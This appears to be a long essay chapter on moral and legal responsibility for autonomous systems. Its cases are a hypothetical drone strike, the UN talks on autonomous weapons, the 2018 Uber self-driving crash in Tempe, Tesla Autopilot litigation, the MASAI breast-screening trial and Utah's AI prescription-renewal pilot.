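Da Silva thinks that grouping these problems together causes confusion, since they have different causes and need different remedies. If the law required the drone's software to produce explanations, the ministry might have better answers for the public, but there would still be nobody to blame. One remedy is therefore unlikely to solve every problem. The list is still useful because the army can tell the family what happened, compensate them and retrain its engineers even if nobody deserves punishment.

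### Dignity and the military organisation

Even if an inquiry did all this, and the major and the manufacturer answered every question, some critics would still object to the way the farmer died. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that letting machines kill people could devalue life and remove the moment in which a person might stop to think. On this view, killing by machine violates the victim's dignity even if the machine is accurate and somebody answers for it afterwards.

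Sparrow's remark about vermin expresses a similar thought, but his demand is easier to satisfy because it requires only that someone be responsible, while the dignity objection requires that someone considered this particular killing. Sparrow later returned to the subject in "Robots and Respect", which prompted Ethics & International Affairs' *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (2016).

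Much ordinary warfare also fails this test. A howitzer crew fires at coordinates without considering the individuals there, so anyone who accepts artillery has to explain what is worse about the drone. One possible answer is that a weapon that targets people sorts them into a category and kills them for fitting it, whereas a shell does not select anyone. This is a serious objection to a weapon that looks for, say, adults carrying long objects. It applies less well to Major Weiss's drone, which was looking for guns and killed the farmer by mistake.

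Spreen answers the dignity objection by arguing that accountability within the military organisation is what matters, as in Luhmann's pension office. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly argues, against Sparrow, that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. This challenges premise 6, because the candidates now include everyone from the officer who launched the weapon to the people who wrote her orders or approved its purchase. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes the related claim that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology.

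Spreen is right that an army can't excuse itself by pointing to the drone. But the comparison with the pension office is weaker in war, because the office can pay Mrs Keller her arrears, while no procedure can correct what happened to the farmer. What people do before the drone takes off therefore matters much more.

An army may also be unwilling to look for its own mistakes. An article summarized by Adam Mickiewicz University argues that philosophers pay too little attention to how real militaries assign responsibility and to the incentives that commanders face. A colonel who reports a wrongful strike may damage her own career and her general's. For Spreen's answer to work, investigators from outside the chain of command would probably need the drone's sensor records and the version of the software it was running that night. They might also need help from the manufacturer, which may have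 something to lose too. Matthias came to see the gap partly as a question of power. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he said that closing it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

Accountability, even with excellent investigators, does not fully answer the dignity objection. The family learns who must explain the death, but the objection was that nobody had thought about the farmer before he died. Anyone convinced by it will want people to have more control over the attack itself.

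### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Campaigners made this demand in 2013, when the British organisation Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Other groups took up the phrase, including the coalition now known as Stop Killer Robots. It reached the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, at the first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts has discussed the subject since 2017.

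In 2019 the countries in the convention endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions about the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines. Sparrow would agree that machines cannot be accountable, but he denied that people could always be responsible. By endorsing the principle, governments committed to avoiding a gap in responsibility, but they did not settle whether this is possible.

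"Meaningful human control" was useful to diplomats partly because it was vague. Governments could support it while disagreeing about which weapons it ruled out. (Philosophers have since worked out more exact conditions, which researchers have applied to self-driving cars.)

A US Defense Department directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the situation, and American officials have argued that no fixed level suits every case. "Judgment" also covers decisions people make before an attack, such as where and when to use a weapon. American officials have said that such judgment does not require anyone to control the weapon by hand.

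Major Weiss could plausibly meet the American standard, because she exercised judgment at nine o'clock, when she chose the drone, the area and the six hours, and checked the curfew. It is much more doubtful that she had meaningful control over the attack at two in the morning, since she did not know it was about to happen and could not have described the target. If a scout had instead reported guns in a particular field, and she had sent the drone to search only that field for ten minutes, still nobody would have approved the final strike, but she would have known roughly what it would hit and when. Limits on area and time can therefore give a commander a good deal of control without a person confirming each target.

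By 2025 the experts' drafts in Geneva combined the two vocabularies and referred to human judgement and control appropriate to the context. The combined wording made agreement easier but postponed the argument about the major's six hours.

Military pressures favour less human control. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that combat would become too fast for people to approve each decision, and that enemies would attack the communication links between weapons and their operators. Once one country had weapons that could fight without supervision, he argued, all the others would have a powerful incentive to build them. He also doubted that leaving the final decision to a human would solve the problem. A fighter pilot who sees only icons marked friend or foe is relying on a computer's judgement even when she pulls the trigger herself. The incentive he predicted helps explain why many governments want rules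 that bind their rivals as well.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st after all-night talks. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be legally binding. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, and around 100 countries supported binding rules.

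The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding commitments, and that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying The Guardian, also describes Russia as dragging out the talks.

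The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Her positive view is partly justified, because the group now has a mandate to produce a text rather than only discuss one, but the governments that refused a binding treaty in November can refuse it again in 2028.

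The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. Major Weiss's drone looks for guns, so a ban on targeting people would not cover it. But it also learns in the field, which might make it unpredictable enough to prohibit. If the manufacturer froze the software before delivery, the drone might be legal within limits on where and for how long she could use it.

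The laws of war still require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The major would have to show that checking the curfew and the reports about the village was enough.

Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single country has a veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined either ban.

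## Self-driving cars: who is the driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was sitting behind the wheel of a Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, while an experimental system built by Uber drove it. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Unlike Major Weiss, who was nowhere near her drone when it hit the tractor, Vasquez had a brake pedal in front of her. At 9.58 the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Whether Vasquez was the driver depends on whether driving means steering and braking, or being the person who is supposed to do so when needed.

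### What the car detected

The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software could classify objects as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

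| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
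| 1.2 | Bicycle | Directly in the car's way |

These reclassifications were disastrous because the software discarded the object's previous positions each time. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software had no record of her movement from which to calculate a direction. It relied instead on what objects of that kind usually do, and vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane. Uber had not programmed the software to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software could have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

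With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent but did not brake for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After that second, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. In that situation, the design did not permit hard braking just to make the impact less severe. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

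The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a reputation to protect and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, a British research centre recreated the situation on a test track, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

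### What the operator and the company were doing

Vasquez's video-streaming account was playing a television show throughout the journey. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

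In the video from the car's forward-facing camera, Herzberg emerges from near darkness about two seconds before the impact. Sheila Polk (2019), a prosecutor who reviewed the case, thought the video probably did not show what had happened and asked for an expert to work out what Vasquez could have seen. In a police test at the same time of night, an officer could make out a pedestrian from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and expected somebody to be there, but even half that distance would have been enough to avoid the collision.

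According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), Vasquez's lawyers said that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet had no record of this. If she was reading work messages, Uber looks more responsible for the distraction, though she still wasn't watching the road.

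Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave the operator a simpler tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber seldom checked the interior videos to see whether operators were paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones and dismissed half of them. Vasquez was not one of the 18, and at the end of 2017 she received an award for her performance. Uber had no safety department for its test cars, so the head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in it.

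A person crossing the road was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they regularly came across pedestrians away from crossings. Uber even trained its operators with dummies that stepped into the road, but it had not prepared its software for such pedestrians.

The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while under the influence of methamphetamine. Under its rules, the agency does not assign blame, so its ranking of causes is not a ranking of moral responsibility, though readers can easily mistake it for one.

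Only Vasquez was prosecuted. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it asked Polk's office, in another county, to decide on charges. Polk wrote a one-page letter finding "no basis for criminal liability" by Uber, without explaining why. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, reports that Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Newsday reports that a prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

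### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used this as a metaphor in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for what can happen to people who operate automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having only limited control over it. The operator then serves as a moral crumple zone, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it rather than people.

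Elish developed the idea from older accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it contained too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators, so they had inferred it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring blockage in the pipes. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the control room's designers.

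Elish does not think every accident creates a moral crumple zone, and she gives the Therac-25 radiation machine as a counterexample. Its operators could not tell that it was delivering overdoses, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects the problem to be worst straight after a highly publicised accident, when few people know what happened but everyone can see who was at the controls. In Tempe, the police chief told a reporter within days that Uber was probably not at fault, and declined to rule out charges against the operator.

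The metaphor fits the outcome of the criminal case, since Vasquez pleaded guilty to a crime and the company did not face charges. It also fits her limited control over the system. She had not disabled the Volvo's brakes, chosen the one-second delay or decided that she should work alone. However, Elish wrote before the final accident report came out, and its evidence about the phone makes Vasquez a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island, who misread a confusing control room while trying to do their jobs. Vasquez could have prevented the crash, or at least reduced its severity, by watching the road.

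Long hours of watching a machine that rarely fails also make people inattentive, much as automation bias makes them accept its output. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and may well have learned to expect that nothing would happen. This explains a wandering mind better than it explains the television show. The show began streaming before the car had reached a public road, so she had apparently decided in advance not to give the road her full attention.

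Suppose another operator never touches her phone. She sees a stopped school bus, looks down at the tablet for three seconds to record it, as Uber has told her to, and the car hits someone. If prosecutors charged her but not Uber, she would be a clear example of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez's case is more mixed because she deserved some blame. But her blame did not reduce anyone else's, and the criminal process treated it almost as if it did.

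Contrary to the other half of Elish's idea, people did not go on regarding the technology as sound. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and Uber later put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's braking switched on, removed the one-second delay and installed cameras that raise an alarm when an operator looks away. These changes are strong evidence that Uber had controlled much more of the risk than Vasquez had.

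### Tracking and tracing

Elish's concept helps us criticise how people assign blame after an accident, but engineers need to know beforehand what sort of control would make blame fair. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the weapons talks in Geneva and set two conditions for it, which they also applied to self-driving cars.

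The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those people have good reason to want the car to stop for pedestrians, it should stop even for those who cross in the wrong place. The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects.

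*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) explains that the two conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A driver who swerves because she sees a child meets this standard, but one whose arm jerks during a seizure does not. In a self-driving car, the mechanism is partly software, and several people may have contributed to it.

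Neither condition requires anyone to hold the steering wheel. A car could be under meaningful human control while everyone in it is asleep, if it responds to the right reasons and a suitable person understands it and takes responsibility for it. A person with her foot over the brake may not be enough for such control if she doesn't know when the car is likely to fail.

The software in Tempe failed at tracking in two ways. For more than four seconds it got the facts wrong. Then it got them roughly right, registering a bicycle directly ahead, but still did not brake. That delay did respond to a reason, because braking suddenly for a false alarm can also cause an accident. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But the risk of a rear-end collision is a weak reason not to brake when a person may be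 about to die.

Uber could reply that the operator was part of the system, and that a car with an attentive operator would have responded to Herzberg and so met the tracking condition. This is fair in principle, and it is the reason for having a safety driver. But the arrangement depended on one person staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do, and Uber had already caught 18 people failing to do so.

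Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez knew that she was supposed to intervene, and her training had covered the system's limitations. The engineers understood the one-second delay far better than she did, but they relied on operators whom they did not supervise. The head of operations was perhaps the best placed to see that unreliable software and unreliable monitoring were a dangerous combination, but had no background in safety. Together, people at Uber understood a lot, but it is doubtful that any one of them understood enough to meet the tracing condition.

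Even if the crash failed both tests, someone may still be responsible for it. Managers can be responsible for putting a system on the road when they should have known that nobody had proper control over it, just as the driver with epilepsy can be responsible for choosing to get into his car. The two conditions are therefore more useful for deciding whether to release a car than for deciding whom to blame after a fatal crash.

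The tracking condition also raises the problem of whose reasons count, because it refers to "relevant" reasons and anyone applying it must first decide which those are. A passenger who is late for a flight wants the car to hurry, the residents of the street want it to drive slowly, and the manufacturer wants a smooth ride that will sell more cars. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that current accounts of meaningful human control are ambiguous and tries to make them precise enough for designers to use. Liu and Xu note that the concept still has no universally accepted definition, and that this makes it hard to write into law.

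I think a more serious weakness of the tracing condition is that a company might satisfy it too easily. It could train one employee thoroughly in how the car fails, tell her that she will answer for any accident, and give her no power to keep a faulty car off the road. She would understand the system and her responsibility for it, but she would still be a moral crumple zone. To prevent this, the condition would have to require authority as well as understanding, much as a bank's reviewer needs the power to change a decision.

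### The car as an agent under supervision

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2017) asks instead what sort of agent a self-driving car is. A car that follows a route, obeys traffic rules and avoids obstacles is pursuing goals within limits, and Nyholm counts this as a form of agency. But he denies that the car acts on its own. People start, supervise and manage it, so he describes the driving as a collaboration between people and a machine, with the people in charge. On this view, the supervisors are responsible, and there is much less reason to fear a responsibility gap.

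This turns the search for a responsible person into more practical questions, such as who can start or stop the car, who is best able to monitor it and who broadly understands how it works. In Tempe, these questions have different answers. Vasquez could stop the car at any moment, while Uber could monitor the whole fleet, change the software and watch the operators. Uber supervised both Vasquez and the car badly.

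"Collaboration" may overstate the relation between Vasquez and the Volvo. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs share an aim and adjust to each other, and each can complain if the other lets go. The Volvo did not share an aim with Vasquez in this way. A critic can accept that people supervise the car and still say that they are using it as a sophisticated instrument. The practical result is much the same, because people are also responsible for how they use instruments.

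A bigger difficulty is that someone can be called a supervisor without being able to supervise. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when a car fails to stop or to warn its backup driver. Nyholm's view is most convincing when the supervisor has the information and time to act, which is more often true of a company reviewing its fleet than of a person with one second to react.

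### Britain divides the driver's job

The law can avoid relying on such a person by dividing the driver's role in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does this for cars that ministers have authorised as self-driving. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is answerable for how the car drives itself. A person in the car who is in a position to take the controls is the "user-in-charge". She generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while the self-driving feature is on.

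Suppose Mr Osei is reading a novel on the motorway while his authorised car drives. If it drifts into another lane and causes a crash, the police will not charge him with careless driving, and the regulator can take action against the company. He still has duties that have little to do with steering, such as having insurance and keeping the car roadworthy. The car may also prompt him to take over, and must give him enough time to do so. If he ignores the prompt and keeps reading, he loses his protection once that time runs out. Some vehicles will have no one in Mr Osei's role of user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will have to oversee their journeys.

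Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer normally pays the victim first, so an injured cyclist does not have to wait for Mr Osei and the company to settle who was to blame. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez. It counts a car as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately, and that monitoring was her job. This rule is sensible because it stops treating people as drivers only when they no longer have to watch the road continuously. It does not make continuous watching any easier for the safety drivers who still test unauthorised cars.

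Ministers must also write safety principles for authorised cars, which have to aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is a test of functional equivalence, and it depends on how people specify the task. In an invented example, careful drivers would cause ten deaths over a certain distance and a self-driving fleet causes six, but any careful driver would have seen two of the six people killed. The fleet is safer in total but worse than a competent driver in those two cases. A regulator that looked only at the total would miss the two families' very good reason to object.

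Most of this system is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the Act in full, and promised permits for small pilot services, such as taxis without safety drivers, from spring 2026. In December 2025 it began gathering evidence on the detailed rules, including those for users-in-charge. The time a person is given to take over will matter a great deal, because someone absorbed in a book needs longer than someone looking out of the window.

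### A jury divides the fault

American courts more often divide responsibility after a crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but required him to pay attention. When he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, the car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted trusting the system too much.

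In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. The victims' lawyers had argued that Tesla exaggerated what Autopilot could do and let drivers use it on roads for which it was not designed. Tesla blamed McGee alone. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the total the company owed to about $243 million.

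In February 2026, the judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal, so the sum may still change.

McGee, who was looking for his phone, made a similar mistake to Vasquez's in Tempe, and he had even more influence over his car because he was pressing the accelerator. Yet the Florida jury could blame both him and the manufacturer. In Arizona, prosecutors had to decide separately whether Vasquez or Uber had committed a crime, and Uber's settlement meant that no civil jury publicly decided its share of the blame. The Florida approach, called comparative fault, protects well against moral crumple zones, but its percentages are less exact than they look. Nobody can measure that a driver is 67 per cent rather than 60 per cent to blame, and a different jury might well have chosen another figure.

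### No driver to ticket

Both of these cars had somebody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but there was nobody to fine. California law already defined the operator of such a car as the person in the driver's seat or, if there isn't one, whoever causes the self-driving technology to engage. This definition was of little use at the roadside because the police's tickets were designed for human drivers.

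A law that took effect in July 2026 lets the police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. The notice goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and is not an ordinary traffic fine. The department decides whether companies may operate driverless cars. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The department also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

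Sending the notice to the company fits Nyholm's view, because the company supervises the car and can change how it drives. For a single U-turn, a notice is milder than the fine a human driver would have had to pay. But a fine changes the behaviour of one driver at most. If ten notices concern the same junction, the department can require the company to correct the fault in every car it runs.

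## Breast screening and prescribing: testing a machine in a doctor's role

People usually compare self-driving cars with human drivers by their crash records, but the two often travel on different roads and in different weather. Medical researchers can make a fairer comparison by choosing at random which patients get the new method. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers did this with more than 100,000 women who came for breast screening.

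European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, because one may notice a cancer the other misses. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to continue doing this. The Swedish researchers wanted to know whether software could safely take over some readings.

### The readings that the software replaced

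In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other group, software first estimated how likely the images were to show cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk examinations to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support. The software therefore replaced the second radiologist in most cases, but a radiologist still read every woman's images.

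Using a machine in breast screening cut radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. If each woman's scans are normally read twice, that leaves about 1.1 readings per woman. Screening with the machine also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next round (or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening). Some of these were already visible on the mammogram, while others grew later.

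Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 women against 93. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers that were eventually diagnosed, and screening without it detected 73.8 per cent. Both correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

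### Passing a non-inferiority test

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin that researchers set before seeing the results.

Suppose a clinic's usual method fails 50 times in every 10,000 patients. The clinic decides in advance that it would accept a cheaper method with fewer than 10 extra failures per 10,000. Because chance affects every trial, the researchers calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the results reasonably well. The new method passes only if the whole interval lies below 10. Three invented trials might turn out like this:

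| Trial | Extra failures per 10,000 (estimate) | 95 per cent confidence interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −4 to 8 | Yes |
| B | 2 | −10 to 14 | No |
| C | 5 | 1 to 9 | Yes |

Trials A and B have the same estimate, but B was too small to rule out 14 extra failures. Trial C's whole interval is above zero, so the new method is very probably worse than the old one. The trial still passes because "non-inferior" means only that the new method is not worse by as much as the margin.

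In MASAI the non-inferiority margin was 20 per cent, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of the control group. They estimated the ratio at 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because the upper limit was below 1.2. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the estimated rate was lower with AI.

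### How many extra cancers are acceptable?

The upper limit of 1.18 is very close to the margin. If the researchers had chosen a margin of 15 per cent, the same results would not have met it.

A 20 per cent increase on the control group's rate would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Nobody can determine from statistics whether that risk is worth taking to save 44 per cent of the readings. A country where women wait months for a mammogram because radiologists are scarce could reasonably accept it, but a country with plenty of radiologists would have much less reason to, especially as the women with the extra interval cancers would not be the people whose time was saved.

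Choosing which outcome to measure is also an ethical judgment. Deaths from breast cancer matter more than interval cancers, but researchers would have to wait many years to count enough deaths. Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute, particularly if researchers also look at how dangerous those cancers are. In MASAI, 75 interval cancers were invasive in the AI group and 89 in the control group, though Gommers and colleagues present this comparison only as descriptive.

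MASAI tested a way of dividing work between radiologists and software, so it did not measure how well the software would do alone. If the radiologists sometimes trusted the software too much, as reviewers of automated decisions often do, the results already include the effect of that. This makes the trial very useful to a hospital that wants to copy the arrangement, but it is less informative about what will happen in twenty years, when many radiologists may never have worked without the software.

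### Renewing a prescription in Utah

A pilot in Utah goes further, because most cases are eventually meant to be handled without a doctor looking at them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system can legally take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals. The system, from the company Doctronic, covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

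Suppose Ruth Hale takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. She proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

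A physician takes over if the database shows a different dose, if Hale's answers conflict or if her case is too complicated. Hale or her pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires a physician to review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

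The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The article also describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10 per cent of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the one in the agreement.

According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

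In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). This was a good reason at that stage, but the first phase is meant to lead to later ones in which a physician will no longer approve every renewal.

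### What the Utah results measure

Doctronic's proposal cited the company's own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2 per cent of the time, but its leading diagnosis matched only 81 per cent of the time. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment (a cold and mild flu may both call for rest and fluids), so the gap suggests that matching the treatment plan was a fairly easy test. Urgent care is also quite different from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

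The first five months of the pilot produced more relevant figures, though from a small sample. If the results are scaled up to 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewing 720. A physician agreed in about 655 of these cases and asked for more information in the other 65, which went to a second physician. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in about 698 of the 720 cases, or 97 per cent. Physicians agreed with the system on about 193 of the 280 requests it did not approve, and thought it had been too cautious on the other 87.

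The 97 per cent figure is biased upward because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so a second opinion could turn an objection into an approval but not the reverse. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review.

The reviewers also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If it didn't ask Hale about a new cough, a common side effect of lisinopril, the physician was unlikely to find out about it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records. A record might help, but it wouldn't include a cough Hale had never mentioned.

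About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and outside testers had found weaknesses that someone might deliberately exploit.

An absence of serious incidents among a small number of patients is encouraging but proves little. By a common rule of thumb, if none of *n* patients suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For 250 patients that is 1.2 per cent, and for 1,250 it is 0.24 per cent, or about one patient in 400.

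Unlike MASAI, the pilot has no randomly chosen comparison group of patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The state therefore can't tell whether the system's patients go without medicine less often, or end up in hospital more often, than they otherwise would.

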